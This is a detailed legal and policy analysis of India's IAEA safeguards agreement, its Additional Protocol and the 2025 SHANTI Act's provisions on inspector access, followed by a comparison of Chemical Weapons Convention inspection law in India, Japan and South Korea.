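Under paragraph 13, India files a declaration of its civilian facilities once it has decided that conditions are right. To open a facility to inspectors, India must also notify the IAEA in writing under paragraph 14(a), and the facility comes under the agreement on the day the IAEA receives the notice. India chooses which facilities to submit "on the basis of its sole determination", and the IAEA cannot demand one that India has left out. The Annex, which lists the facilities covered by the agreement, was empty when India signed.

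India has less freedom with foreign supplies. It decides whether to import them, but it must notify the IAEA within four weeks of their arrival and say where they will go. Before India moves them to an unlisted plant, the IAEA must confirm that it has arranged to safeguard them there (paragraph 34). An unlisted reactor therefore cannot burn imported uranium without safeguards, which gives India a reason to list any reactor it wants to run on foreign fuel.

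Removing a facility is much harder than adding one. Safeguards on a facility end only when India and the IAEA jointly determine that it is no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity (paragraph 32). The agreement lasts until safeguards have ended on every item, or until both parties agree to terminate it. India's terms for removal are stricter than those of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, whose voluntary agreements allow them to withdraw facilities.

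### What inspectors may do there

The IAEA's basic right is that it "may inspect any items subject to this Agreement" (paragraph 55). Routine inspections involve much the same audits, measurements and samples as those under other agreements (paragraph 59). The IAEA must keep the number, length and intensity of inspections to the minimum that effective safeguards require. If India regards design information as sensitive, it can insist that the IAEA examine the documents in India.

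The limit on routine inspections of a reactor depends on the largest of three quantities: the material in the reactor, the material passing through it in a year, and the plutonium or other fissionable material it could produce in a year. The agreement measures all three in effective kilograms. Natural uranium counts at one ten-thousandth of its weight, so a reactor holding 56 tonnes has 5.6 effective kilograms, which would allow two inspections a year. Plutonium counts at its full weight, so if the same reactor could produce 70 kilograms of it a year, the limit would be based on those 70 effective kilograms instead, and the IAEA would have a right of access at all times.

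Where the IAEA has that right, it may inspect without notice as far as effective safeguards require (paragraph 60). When deciding how often to visit, it must consider that India has reprocessing plants, which could extract the plutonium from spent fuel.

The IAEA may also carry out a special inspection if a report from India indicates that one is desirable, or if an unforeseen event requires immediate action. It informs the Board afterwards and needs no fresh consent from India. The inspection must still concern an item covered by the agreement. If spent fuel vanished from a listed reactor, the agreement would still cover the fuel wherever India had taken it, and the IAEA could claim a right to inspect it. But the agreement gives inspectors no right to search unlisted plants to find it.

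### The list, and what India has left off it

Ramakumar lists 26 facilities that India had offered by May 2018.

| Site | Facilities | India's notice |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Fuel Complex, Hyderabad | Six fuel-processing and fabrication plants | October 2009 |
| Tarapur | Reactors 1 and 2 | October 2009 |
| Tarapur | Spent fuel store; nuclear material store | December 2012; March 2014 |
| Rajasthan | Reactors 1, 2, 5 and 6 | October 2009 |
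| Rajasthan | Reactors 3 and 4 | March 2010 |
| Kudankulam | Reactors 1 and 2 | October 2009 |
| Kudankulam | Reactors 3 and 4 | May 2018 |
| Kakrapar | Reactors 1 and 2 | December 2010 |
| Kakrapar | Reactors 3 and 4 | September 2017 |
| Narora | Reactors 1 and 2 | December 2014 |

The list has grown since. The IAEA's web page *Agreement Between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, which collects the agreement's published updates, includes additions dated January 2020, August 2020 and January 2023. Each must cover at least one facility, so the total is at least 29.

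India kept to its separation plan's timetable. The notice for Narora on 12 December 2014 brought the number of listed power reactors to the promised 14. India then listed four more than it had originally offered, although it had also promised to list future civilian reactors.

The separation plan left out eight power reactors: two at Tarapur, two at Kalpakkam near Chennai and four at Kaiga in Karnataka. It also left out the fast breeder reactors at Kalpakkam, which can produce more plutonium than they consume, and the facilities that serve the weapons programme. None of the 26 facilities is an enrichment or reprocessing plant. If India offered an enrichment plant, it and the IAEA would first have to agree on procedures under paragraph 86. Under paragraph 11(f), a reprocessing plant can come under safeguards temporarily while it handles safeguarded fuel.

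### An Additional Protocol without complementary access

India's Additional Protocol entered into force in July 2014. States with comprehensive agreements must accept every measure in the model text, but the IAEA's Board allowed other states to choose which ones to accept, and India accepted only a few.

| Model Protocol | Subject | India's Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2.a.(i) | Fuel-cycle research without nuclear material | Absent |
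| Article 2.a.(iii) | Buildings on nuclear sites | Absent |
| Article 2.a.(iv) and (v) | Specialised manufacturing; uranium mines | Absent |
| Article 2.a.(ix) | Exports of listed equipment | Included |
| Article 2.a.(x) | Ten-year plans for the fuel cycle | Absent |
| Articles 4 to 9 | Complementary access, managed access and wide-area sampling | Absent |
| Articles 11 and 12 | Designation of inspectors; visas | Included |
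| Articles 14 and 15 | Communications; confidentiality | Included |

India's Protocol gives the IAEA no complementary access. It requires India to tell the IAEA more about what it sells abroad and makes it easier to send inspectors to places they could already visit, but it does not let them visit anywhere new. If the IAEA suspected that an Indian workshop was making centrifuge parts, it could not demand even dust samples, which Japan would have to help it obtain in the same situation.

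Ramakumar points out that India is the only country with an INFCIRC/66-type agreement that also has an Additional Protocol. The only other countries with this type of agreement are Pakistan and Israel, so this is a low standard of comparison. Export reports have some value because they can help the IAEA check what a buyer in another country has declared.

### Whether the arrangement is weak

Ramakumar defends paragraphs 11(f), 25, 30(d) and 96 against the charge that they give India too much flexibility. All four deal with the places where safeguarded and unsafeguarded material meet.

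Temporary safeguards under paragraph 11(f) allow the same plant to process safeguarded fuel one month and unsafeguarded fuel the next. Inspectors can follow the safeguarded batch but have no general right to know what the plant does before or after processing it.

Paragraph 25 applies when an unlisted reactor burns a mixture of safeguarded and other fuel. If less than 30 per cent of the fissionable isotopes come from the safeguarded fuel, only the corresponding share of the plutonium produced comes under safeguards. At 30 per cent or more, all of it does. If the share is 20 per cent and the reactor makes 50 kilograms of plutonium, 10 kilograms come under safeguards and India may use the other 40 as it likes. The rule is proportionate, since the 40 kilograms correspond to India's own fuel, but foreign uranium has still helped to keep an unsafeguarded reactor running.

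The rules on substitution and blending are harder to exploit than they first appear. Under paragraph 30(d), India may take material out of safeguards if the IAEA agrees and India replaces it with the same element, with at least as much fissionable content and a similar or higher concentration. India therefore cannot withdraw good plutonium and replace it with poor plutonium. Paragraph 96 protects the fissionable content when materials are blended. If India blended 10 kilograms of safeguarded plutonium, 70 per cent of it fissionable, with 90 kilograms of unsafeguarded plutonium at 95 per cent, the mixture would be 92.5 per cent fissionable. At least 7.6 kilograms of the mixture would have to stay under safeguards, because that amount contains 7 kilograms of fissionable plutonium, as much as the original safeguarded material did.

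Ramakumar's main answer is that these provisions come from the IAEA's standard text for item-specific agreements. He says India had operated under them for decades, with safeguarded and unsafeguarded work side by side, and that the IAEA had concluded every year that the safeguarded items remained in peaceful use. He finds it "very intriguing" that the same provisions should have become a problem only in INFCIRC/754.

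That answers the charge that India won special loopholes, but it does not show that the standard text is strong enough. The text dates from the 1960s. The Suppliers Group's exemption allowed India to import far more uranium than before, so any weakness in the rules on mixing matters more in practice. The IAEA's yearly conclusion covers only the safeguarded items, so it cannot show whether the civilian programme helps the military one.

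The broadest objection to the 2005 bargain is that, even without any breach, every tonne of uranium India imports for a listed reactor frees a tonne of its own for reactors that inspectors never see. Ramakumar replies that the number of power reactors under safeguards had risen by 28 per cent from the original 14, while the number outside had not increased. He adds that listed reactors produced more than 76 per cent of India's nuclear electricity, compared with the 65 per cent that he attributes to the separation plan for 2014.

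These figures show that the civilian programme grew under safeguards, as India had promised. They are a poor guide to how India uses its uranium, because the unlisted reactors can receive more Indian fuel, or burn it in a way that yields better plutonium for weapons, without any change in their number. The reactor count also omits the prototype breeder at Kalpakkam, which was not yet operating when Ramakumar wrote.

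The preamble raised a separate worry because it states that India "may take corrective measures" to keep its civilian reactors running if foreign fuel supplies fail, and the agreement does not define these measures. India might argue that they include taking a reactor off the list. The operative text weighs against that reading. It requires a joint decision to end safeguards on a facility, and it states that safeguards are meant to prevent withdrawal from civilian use "at any time". Stockpiling fuel or finding another supplier would fit the phrase "corrective measures" better.

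### The state as owner

India did not need a statute like Japan's Article 68 for its first decades of inspection, because *The Atomic Energy Act, 1962* allowed only the central government and bodies it controlled to run nuclear power plants. The state-owned Nuclear Power Corporation of India operates the reactors on the list, and the Department of Atomic Energy runs the Nuclear Fuel Complex directly. An IAEA inspector at Narora enters with the owner's permission. If a plant manager refused, the government could order the manager to let the inspector in, as any employer could.

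The 1962 Act's powers to obtain information (section 7) and to enter and inspect premises (section 8) belong to the Indian government. Ramakumar calls the Act the "mother Act" of all atomic energy work in India. He says the detailed safeguards duties come from India's international agreements, and that the Department's Nuclear Controls and Planning Wing carries them out with the operators. Preparing to move to the new agreement took almost three years. Operators had to change their record systems and send accounting reports electronically in a new format, and remote monitoring of a storage facility was difficult to install.

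Relying on the government's consent works well while the government owns every site that inspectors visit, but it fails once a private company owns the reactor, because a treaty does not change private rights in India until Parliament passes a law.

### A new Act, and whether it is in force

Parliament has now allowed private ownership of nuclear power plants. *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Act* (The Gazette of India, 2025), known as the SHANTI Act (Act No. 39 of 2025), repeals the 1962 Act and lets any company incorporated in India apply for a licence to build, own and operate a plant. Only the central government and bodies it wholly owns may still manage spent fuel, including reprocessing it, or produce heavy water. The same applies to enrichment, unless the government notifies otherwise. The state can continue to admit inspectors to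 the facilities reserved for it, as their owner.

Sources differ on whether the Act has taken effect. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* says it took effect on 21 December 2025, the day it was published in the Gazette. Chambers' *Nuclear Energy Act Transforming India's Nuclear Energy Landscape* says it takes effect on dates that the government will officially announce. ThePrint's *What do the SHANTI Act rules say?* (August 2026) still describes the end of the government's control over the sector as about to happen.

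The Act supports the second view. Under section 1(2), it comes into force on a date that the government appoints by notification in the Gazette, and the government may choose different dates for different provisions. Publishing the Act does not count as such a notification. The Department of Atomic Energy has been slow to issue one before. It brought Act No. 5 of 2016, which amended the 1962 Act, into force only on 15 May 2023 (Department of Atomic Energy, 2023).

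The government's conduct also suggests that the new system is not yet running. On 23 July 2026 it told Parliament that it had granted no private licences and would consider applications only after it had notified the rules, according to Webindia123's *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted as SHANTI Act rules* (2026). The Department of Atomic Energy published draft rules on 14 August and, as its *Public Consultation on Draft SHANTI Rules and Draft SHANTI Regulations* (2026) records, took comments until 4 September. The rules were still drafts two days later, when Business Standard's *NTPC suggests four amendments to draft SHANTI rules for nuclear power* (2026) reported the changes that NTPC, a state-owned power company, wanted. The department's list of announcements, which runs into the autumn of 2026, includes the consultation but no final rules.

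Without a commencement notification, no section of the SHANTI Act is in force and the 1962 Act remains the law. That is the most likely position in December 2026. The drafting of rules does not by itself show that the new Act is in force, because Indian law allows a government to make rules under an Act before it commences, to take effect when it does. When the new Act commences, section 91 will keep existing rules and orders in force where they are consistent with it.

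### What the SHANTI Act means by safeguards

The Act never mentions the IAEA or its inspectors, though section 13 does refer to an international instrument, the convention on compensation for nuclear damage. Section 2(41) defines safeguards as the measures needed to keep source and fissile material "controlled and accounted for" in accordance with the Act. Source material means uranium and thorium in various forms, and fissile material includes plutonium and uranium-235. The definition therefore describes a national system of accounting, and it applies whether or not a facility is on the IAEA's list.

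In the Department of Atomic Energy's *Safeguards under SHANTI Act* (2026), a minister's answer to Parliament also treats safeguards as a domestic matter. A member asks about safeguards for the state's sovereignty over nuclear material. The minister replies that licensees will be responsible for continuous monitoring, accounting and surveillance, and that enrichment and certain other activities stay with the government. The answer does not mention international inspection.

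The government could nevertheless use three provisions to extend India's international duties to a private plant, and so require the company to admit IAEA inspectors, without going back to Parliament. Section 3(4)(a) places all source and fissile material under the government's control for accounting, and subjects it to "such safeguards as may be specified by the Central Government". Section 10(1)(b) requires a licensee to handle material subject to any safeguards in the purchase agreement, which would cover conditions set by a foreign seller. Section 7 allows the government to attach prescribed terms to a licence.

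It is not yet clear whether the rules will provide for IAEA inspectors. World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* describes drafts that cover licences for reactors and fuel plants, mining, trade and transport, and conditions for foreign reactor designs. Its summary does not mention IAEA inspectors. Such a provision would fit naturally in the rules on safeguards terms under section 10(2) and on the manner of inspection under section 28(2).

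### Who may enter a private plant

Section 10(3)(d) obliges every licensee to give access to "the authorised representatives of the Central Government and the Board". The Board is the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board, India's safety regulator, and the Act defines the Central Government as the Department of Atomic Energy. An IAEA inspector represents neither, and the IAEA would be unlikely to accept that designation for its inspectors, since its staff may not take instructions from any government.

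Section 28 is more promising. It lets "any person authorised by the Central Government or the Board", including their own officers, enter and inspect any licensed facility. An authorised person may also enter other premises if they have reason to believe that nuclear work, including the manufacture of nuclear equipment, is being done there. The section does not require this person to be an official or an Indian, so the Department could probably authorise an IAEA inspector.

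Section 28 would still leave two problems. It allows entry only "at all reasonable hours", while INFCIRC/754 gives the IAEA access to large reactors at all times, so a company could refuse an inspector at two in the morning and claim that the Act allowed it. Section 28(2) also describes inspection as checking compliance with the Act, its rules and the licence, whereas an IAEA inspector checks India's compliance with a treaty. A licence condition that repeated the IAEA's rights would solve both problems.

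The Act is stricter about what visitors may learn. Section 39 lets the government restrict information about the location and quantity of nuclear material, or the design of a plant, if it considers the information harmful to national security or the public interest. Nobody may then disclose or obtain it, and disclosure carries up to ten years in prison. An operator would need a clear exception to show an inspector such records. Section 40 lets the government declare a plant a prohibited area, where visitors need permission to enter or take photographs. For a listed facility, the government would have to draft these orders so that they did not obstruct the inspections it had promised.

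The Act also does not expressly authorise the IAEA to install seals or cameras. Section 31 deals with sealing, but as a sanction after an investigation. A seal that shows whether anyone has opened a container would need a legal basis in the safeguards that the government specifies under section 3(4)(a), or in the licence.

Section 25 lets the government exempt facilities and materials from the Board's authority for national defence and security, and set up other bodies to regulate them, including on safeguards. The government can also set up such bodies for the design and development of advanced reactors. IAEA access depends on India's notice under paragraph 14, whether or not a facility is exempt from the Board's authority. But an exemption lets India keep its unlisted facilities separate from its civilian ones in domestic law as well.

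### If a private operator refused

Suppose an Indian company buys a foreign reactor, the government lists it under India's safeguards agreement, and the company later turns away an IAEA inspector. The agreement does not require the owner's consent to the listing, and the company could not have the reactor removed from the list by asking the government to change its mind.

Whether an operator commits an offence by refusing to admit an IAEA inspector depends on what the government has done beforehand. Under section 71(2), obstructing "any authority or officer" who is exercising powers under the Act carries up to three years in prison, a fine, or both. An IAEA inspector authorised under section 28 exercises such a power, but may not count as an authority or officer. Having an Indian official accompany the inspector would remove that doubt. If the government had specified admission of the IAEA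 as a safeguards requirement, section 71(1)(c) would apply instead, with a sentence of up to five years. A court can hear either charge only after a complaint by someone the Department or the Board has authorised, so the IAEA could not start a prosecution.

The company could also lose its licence under section 8. The Department would then take control of the plant and ensure that it met its safeguards obligations. The government would be the operator again and could admit the inspectors itself.

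Unlike the nuclear statutes of Japan and South Korea, India's law also provides for searches that can be used against an owner who refuses. Section 30 lets the government or the Board authorise an officer to search any place and seize records or material if there are reasonable grounds to believe that someone has violated the Act or is likely to. The officer can call on the police. The power belongs to Indian officers, and the Act does not specify whether an IAEA inspector may accompany them. The officers could at least secure the material until the inspector's right to enter was settled.

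A licence condition would cover almost every private place that the IAEA can currently ask to visit in India, because operating a reactor and possessing nuclear fuel both require a licence. The main exception is for small quantities of fuel that the government permits for research. India does not need a provision like Japan's "any other place", because it never promised the IAEA access to ordinary workshops. If it accepted complementary access in future, licence conditions would no longer be enough. Section 28 would let the Department authorise entry to an unlicensed workshop only if there was reason to believe that nuclear work was under way there, and the IAEA often asks for access to find out whether it is.

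## Chemical weapons inspections in the three states

India admits foreign inspectors to chemical plants about twice a month under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although it has not promised the IAEA access to ordinary private workshops. The Convention has bound Japan, South Korea and India on the same terms since April 1997. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. They mostly visit commercial plants that make ordinary goods such as pesticides, dyes and plastics, so the Convention is the closest existing comparison for inspecting businesses that have no connection with weapons.

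### What a state declares

Many chemicals that could serve as weapons also have large civilian markets. Phosgene, for example, killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. The treaty (OPCW, *Chemical Weapons Convention*) therefore sorts the most sensitive chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals form a fourth group, because an owner could convert some of these plants to make nerve agents.

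Every year each state collects figures from its companies and declares them to the OPCW. Small producers may have to declare without ever being inspected. The thresholds and notice periods below come from *Verification*, a guide by India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention (NACWC), the government office that handles these inspections.

| Group | Example | Yearly amount that opens a plant to inspection | Minimum notice | Longest inspection |
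|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Any declared facility | 24 hours | Depends on the facility |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ink ingredient from which mustard gas can be made | 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial solvents | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

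The Convention's Verification Annex, which contains the detailed inspection rules, also limits how often inspectors may come. For Schedule 3 plants and the fourth group together, the yearly maximum for one state is:

maximum inspections = 3 + 5% of the declared plant sites, or 20 if that is lower

A state with 100 such sites can receive up to eight inspections a year. The limit stops rising at 20, which a state reaches with 340 sites. Schedule 2 plants fall outside this formula, but each can receive at most two inspections a year.

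### A routine inspection

The OPCW selects the plant, and nobody has to accuse the owner of wrongdoing first. In India, the NACWC acknowledges the notice within an hour and tells the company when the inspectors will arrive and who they are. It then sends its own officers ahead to help the plant prepare. The inspectors bring equipment from a list that the treaty's members have approved, and the state may check the equipment at the border.

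At the plant, the staff give a briefing of up to three hours, including a tour. The inspectors then compare records of purchases, production, processing and sales to draw up a material balance, much as an IAEA inspector does with uranium. At Schedule 3 and ordinary organic plants, they check whether the declaration is right and whether the site is making any Schedule 1 chemical. They may ask for samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. Plant staff normally take the sample while the inspectors watch, and the team analyses it on site where it can.

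Before leaving, the inspectors write up preliminary findings, which the company and the national authority review. India receives the final report for comment within ten days, according to the NACWC.

Five days' notice is long compared with the 24 hours that the IAEA normally gives for complementary access. Inspectors can still check whether a plant's records fit its equipment and sales, since an owner cannot easily rebuild a factory in five days. But someone making a few kilograms of nerve agent in a back room could move the apparatus overnight, well before inspectors arrived. Routine inspections also cover only plants that the state has declared.

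### Challenge inspections

Article IX of the Convention covers undeclared sites. Any member state may request a challenge inspection of any facility or location in another member state, public or private, to resolve a question about possible non-compliance, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. This goes well beyond the Additional Protocol, under which the IAEA itself decides where to request access and a state that cannot open a private building may offer an alternative.

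The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection request that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. It must do so within 12 hours, with the votes of three quarters of its members, or 31. Otherwise the inspection goes ahead. Requiring a vote to stop an inspection rather than to start one makes it much harder for a suspected state's allies to protect it.

Part X of the Verification Annex sets the timetable for challenge inspections. Only inspectors whom the OPCW has designated for these inspections may take part. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces Part X under the title *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

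1. The state receives at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border.
2. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the state must start recording all vehicles that leave the site.
3. Within 36 hours of arrival, the team must be at the edge of the site. If the state disputes the boundary that the requesting state drew, the two sides negotiate there.
4. Within 108 hours of arrival, the team must be inside.
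5. The inspection may then last up to 84 hours, unless the state agrees to more.

A state that uses all the time it is allowed can therefore keep inspectors out of the site for five days after the first notice, which is also the notice period for a routine inspection of a phosgene plant. Unlike in a routine inspection, the inspectors spend most of that time at the gate. They may check lorries on their way out, but not people or private cars, so someone could carry out quite a lot of evidence in a briefcase.

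### Managed access

The same part of the annex contains the most detailed rules on managed access in any of the treaties that bind the three states. The state may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- cover displays, stores and equipment;
- log off computers and switch off instruments that show data;
- limit the analysis of samples to whether scheduled chemicals are present;
- ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them;
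- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain areas.

These measures work because inspectors only need to know whether a listed chemical is present. An analysis can be limited to reporting that, without revealing the composition of a new drug.

The annex also addresses constitutional limits. The state must give "the greatest degree of access taking into account any constitutional obligations" on property rights and searches. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern by other means, and it may not use these limits to hide a violation. A country whose courts require a warrant can comply by getting one quickly. It can also admit the inspectors to part of the building and offer documents about the rest, though the inspectors may remain unconvinced.

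### Who may enter under Japanese and Indian law

The Convention requires every member to legislate, and the statutes of Japan and India reach much the same places by opposite methods of drafting.

Japan passed its law in a hurry after members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, and published the Act on 5 April. The Act's chapter on international inspection took effect two years later, when the Convention did. The English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and Control of Specific Chemicals* (1995), includes amendments up to Act No. 68 of 2022. India's Parliament passed its statute in August 2000, as NACWC's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (2000) records, and most of it came into force on 1 July 2005.

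| | Japan | India |
|---|---|---|
| Who enters | Persons appointed by the OPCW | Inspectors designated by the OPCW |
| Routine inspections | Places that handle toxic chemicals or their ingredients | Anyone who makes or uses scheduled chemicals, or makes other organic chemicals |
| Challenge inspections | "other places as designated by the international organization" | "any Facility or location pursuant to Article IX" |
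| Escort | Official of the industry ministry, in some cases with one from the Foreign Ministry | Enforcement officer |
| Samples | Minimum needed for testing, without payment | Allowed, but no analysis abroad |
| Seals and instruments | Seals or devices at plants licensed to make the most sensitive chemicals | Protection for any equipment the inspectors install |
| Business secrets | No specific clause | Offence to disclose confidential information |
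| Obstruction | Fine of up to 300,000 yen | One year to life in prison, plus a fine |

Article 30 of Japan's Act covers both kinds of inspection in one sentence. It refers to challenge inspections only indirectly, in paragraph 2, which lets an official of another member state observe. The Convention provides for such an observer only in challenge inspections, where the accusing state may want to observe the inspection itself. An owner who blocks the observer commits an offence, just as if they had blocked the inspectors.

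Oddly, the Japanese Act gives the OPCW wider access than it gives Japan's own officials. Under Article 33, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry may inspect only companies that make, import, use or have to destroy "specific chemicals", the most tightly controlled group. An ordinary pesticide factory has to report its production to the ministry, but the ministry cannot inspect it under that article. If the OPCW selects the factory, a ministry official accompanies the foreign inspectors under Article 30. The ministry does make preliminary visits where it thinks they are needed for an inspection to run smoothly, but at an ordinary factory these presumably depend on the owner's consent. Under the nuclear law, by contrast, the regulator has its own right to visit any place of interest to the IAEA.

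India's statute names each type of inspection and lists the inspectors' rights. Section 19, set out in NACWC's *Inspection, Search, Seizure and Forfeiture*, lets inspectors interview staff, demand relevant records and draw samples. They may photograph an object or building if a question about it remains unresolved. The section also gives them any other right that the Convention provides. Plant managers in India can therefore learn most of what to expect from the statute itself, without having to look up the treaty as managers in Japan do.

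Under section 3 of the Act, the provisions of the Convention printed in its Schedule also "shall have the force of law in India", whatever any other law may provide. They therefore bind private owners, which a treaty in India does not usually do. India has not given its nuclear agreements the force of law in this way.

### Escorts, samples and secrets

The Convention lets the state decide whether to send an escort. The Japanese and Indian statutes both require one, but the consequences differ if the escort does not arrive. In Japan, foreign inspectors may legally enter only "in the presence of" an official. Section 19(4) of India's Act instead places the duty on the enforcement officer, who "shall accompany" the team. Inspectors in India could therefore argue that they may still inspect without the officer, although they would have to wait to interview staff because the Act requires the officer's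 presence for interviews.

Japan requires its escorts to watch the inspection and to try to ensure that it goes "appropriately and smoothly within the scope of the Chemical Weapons Convention". They carry a card that identifies them in English as members of the Japanese escort team. The ministry's regulations require the back of the card to state the inspectors' powers and the fine for refusing, which is useful if a security guard has never heard of the OPCW. The ministry can add staff from the National Institute of Technology and Evaluation, a government testing body.

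In India, escort officers have to help the inspectors, but the NACWC's guide for these officers also tells them to ensure that the company's confidential information and interests are protected. These duties need not conflict when the inspectors only want to check that the factory's chemical records add up, but they would in a challenge inspection if the company claimed that the room the inspectors wanted to see was a trade secret.

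Section 19(7) is a bigger problem because it forbids sending any sample to a laboratory outside India. The Verification Annex lets the OPCW send samples off-site, but at least two laboratories it has approved must analyse each one. Unless two approved laboratories in India were available, the OPCW could not follow its own rules without breaking Indian law. The ban protects commercial formulas, but in a serious dispute it would also keep the evidence in the country under suspicion.

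### India's power to refuse

Section 4 lets the Indian government deny a request to inspect a "Chemical Weapons Production Facility" if it considers the inspection against India's national security or economic interests. The Convention gives no member such a right, so India would violate it by using section 4 to refuse an inspection that the Convention requires.

Section 4 applies only to facilities for producing chemical weapons, not to chemical plants in general. If another state accused India of making nerve agents at a fertiliser works, the government would deny that the works was a weapons facility. To rely on section 4, it would have to treat the works as one, which is close to admitting the charge. The government could have used the power more easily for the production sites that India declared when it joined, but the OPCW inspected those long ago.

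The United States did this before India. Its 1998 implementing statute lets the president refuse an inspection of any facility on national security grounds and requires samples to stay in the country. That precedent made it harder for anyone in Washington to complain about India's law.

### Penalties for obstruction

The two states differ most on punishment. In Japan, a person who refuses, obstructs or evades an OPCW inspection, or won't answer a question, can be fined up to 300,000 yen, and so can the company. That is less than a third of the maximum fine for turning away IAEA inspectors. The chemical law is stricter than the nuclear law in one respect, because it punishes people for not answering questions even at a private site that Japan never declared.

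NACWC's *Offences and Penalties* lists the Indian penalties. Under section 45, anyone who delays or obstructs an inspection team faces between one year and life in prison, with a fine of up to 100,000 rupees. The Act sets the same range for using chemical weapons. An owner can infer very little about the likely sentence from such a wide range, and it is hard to imagine a judge jailing someone for life for keeping a storeroom locked. But even the minimum is far more than a Japanese owner risks. Managers can share the company's liability unless they show that they did not know of the offence or took proper care to prevent it.

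The same penalty applies to anyone who unlawfully discloses confidential information that Indian officials obtained from a company. This protects the company against its own government better than anything in the Japanese Act. It offers less protection against the foreign inspectors, who have immunity and answer to the OPCW under the Convention's confidentiality rules.

India's officers may also force their way in. If they have reason to believe that a building holds evidence of an offence under the Act, section 23 lets them search it without a warrant in daylight and "break open any door" if they meet resistance. Obstructing inspectors is an offence, so a refusal could give the officers grounds to search. But a court cannot try the case unless the central government approves the prosecution, so a government that sympathised with the owner could block it.

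These penalties may have changed recently. *The Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Act, 2026* (Gazette of India, 2026) amends many Indian statutes, listed in its schedule, and revises fines and penalties. The changes take effect on dates the government appoints. Anyone relying on section 45 should check the schedule first.

### South Korea's Act

South Korea's statute took its present form in 2006. It bans chemical and biological weapons and controls the production of and trade in certain chemicals and biological agents. A UN record of national laws cites Article 4(2) for the ban on making such weapons. The 1540 Committee (2010), the Security Council body that monitors states' controls on weapons of mass destruction, also lists penal provisions in the Act. The OPCW's compendium of national laws lists the Act under an older title that mentions only chemical weapons, so a reader who starts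 there may find a superseded text.

South Korea's constitution makes the country's duty to admit OPCW inspectors part of domestic law, as it does with the nuclear agreements. But what a factory owner risks by refusing them depends on the Act's clauses on entry and punishment. Those clauses can't be inferred from Japanese or Indian law, because Japan and India differ so widely from each other on both points.

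### Stockpiles and factory inspections

India and South Korea had chemical weapons to destroy when they joined the Convention. In 1997 India declared about 1,044 tonnes of agent, nearly all of it mustard gas, although in 1992 it had renounced chemical weapons in a joint declaration with Pakistan. It finished destroying the stockpile under OPCW inspection in March 2009, shortly before its extended deadline.

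South Korea has never publicly confirmed that it had a chemical weapons stockpile. Outside estimates put it at around 600 tonnes, and destruction ended in July 2008. Inspectors watched the destruction for years, but OPCW reports refer to the owner only as "a State Party", because the Convention lets a member classify what it declares. The Ministry of National Defense's *2018 Defense White Paper* (2018) mentions only that the ministry meets its defence-related obligations through measures including regular inspections.

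Japan had no stockpile to destroy at home, but it declared a chemical weapons production facility, Aum Shinrikyo's sarin plant. The case shows that a weapons site can belong to a private group rather than a government.

The NACWC counts 393 industry inspections in India from 1997 to the end of November 2024, including 226 at plants making ordinary organic chemicals and only 15 at Schedule 1 facilities. India had 22 inspections in each of 2022 and 2023 and 24 in the first eleven months of 2024, close to the level before the pandemic. It has never exceeded the treaty's ceiling of 20 inspections a year for Schedule 3 and ordinary plants, though it reached that ceiling in 2014 and 2017.

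At least 23 of these inspections took place before the Indian Act came into force in July 2005. India therefore admitted OPCW inspectors to its factories for eight years before any statute required the owners to let them in. Consent was evidently enough at the start, when there were one to six inspections a year. The number rose from three in 2005 to twelve in 2006. The new Act may have contributed, but the OPCW was also expanding its industry inspections worldwide in those years.

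Japan and South Korea have large chemical industries too, and the same formula limits each to 20 inspections a year at Schedule 3 and ordinary plants. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year worldwide before the pandemic, and about a tenth of those in 2019 were in India. The 2026 budget planned for only 210, a cut that India opposed. India (2026) reported that the year's inspections were on track by March and hoped for a return to 241 in 2027.

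### A power that nobody has used

No challenge inspection has taken place in these three states or anywhere else in the Convention's almost thirty years. Yet Gade, a retired Indian officer who spent nearly a decade as a chief inspector at the OPCW, calls the mechanism the Convention's most significant aspect (Gade 2013).

One reason is that a request is a public accusation. The accusing state may have to reveal how it got its information, and the accused state may request an inspection in return. If the inspectors arrive on the fifth day and find an empty room, the suspect can present the result as proof of its innocence. States have preferred less confrontational measures. In 2021, after the poisoning of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny, 45 states used Article IX to put written questions to Russia but didn't request an inspection.

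The power to request an inspection may still deter governments from building secret plants, since a rival could one day send inspectors, though nobody can count the plants it has prevented. But the threat becomes less believable each time a suspicion passes without a request. The lack of requests also leaves the widest entry powers in Japan's and India's chemical statutes untested. No court has had to decide what happens when an owner with no chemical business refuses entry. Routine inspections have remained in use, probably because they don't involve an accusation.

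### Why India accepted this for chemicals

India needed a statute because its chemical factories, unlike its nuclear plants, belong largely to private companies. A committee of the Indian Parliament also noted that the Convention requires each member to legislate. Parliament knew how far inspections could reach, because the bill's stated reasons, reproduced on Indian Kanoon, mention challenge inspections "at short notice on any facility or location".

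Indian governments usually say that India agreed to such inspections because the Convention is non-discriminatory: it has no privileged class of members, and every state has to destroy its weapons and accept the same inspectors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, puts five states in a separate class.

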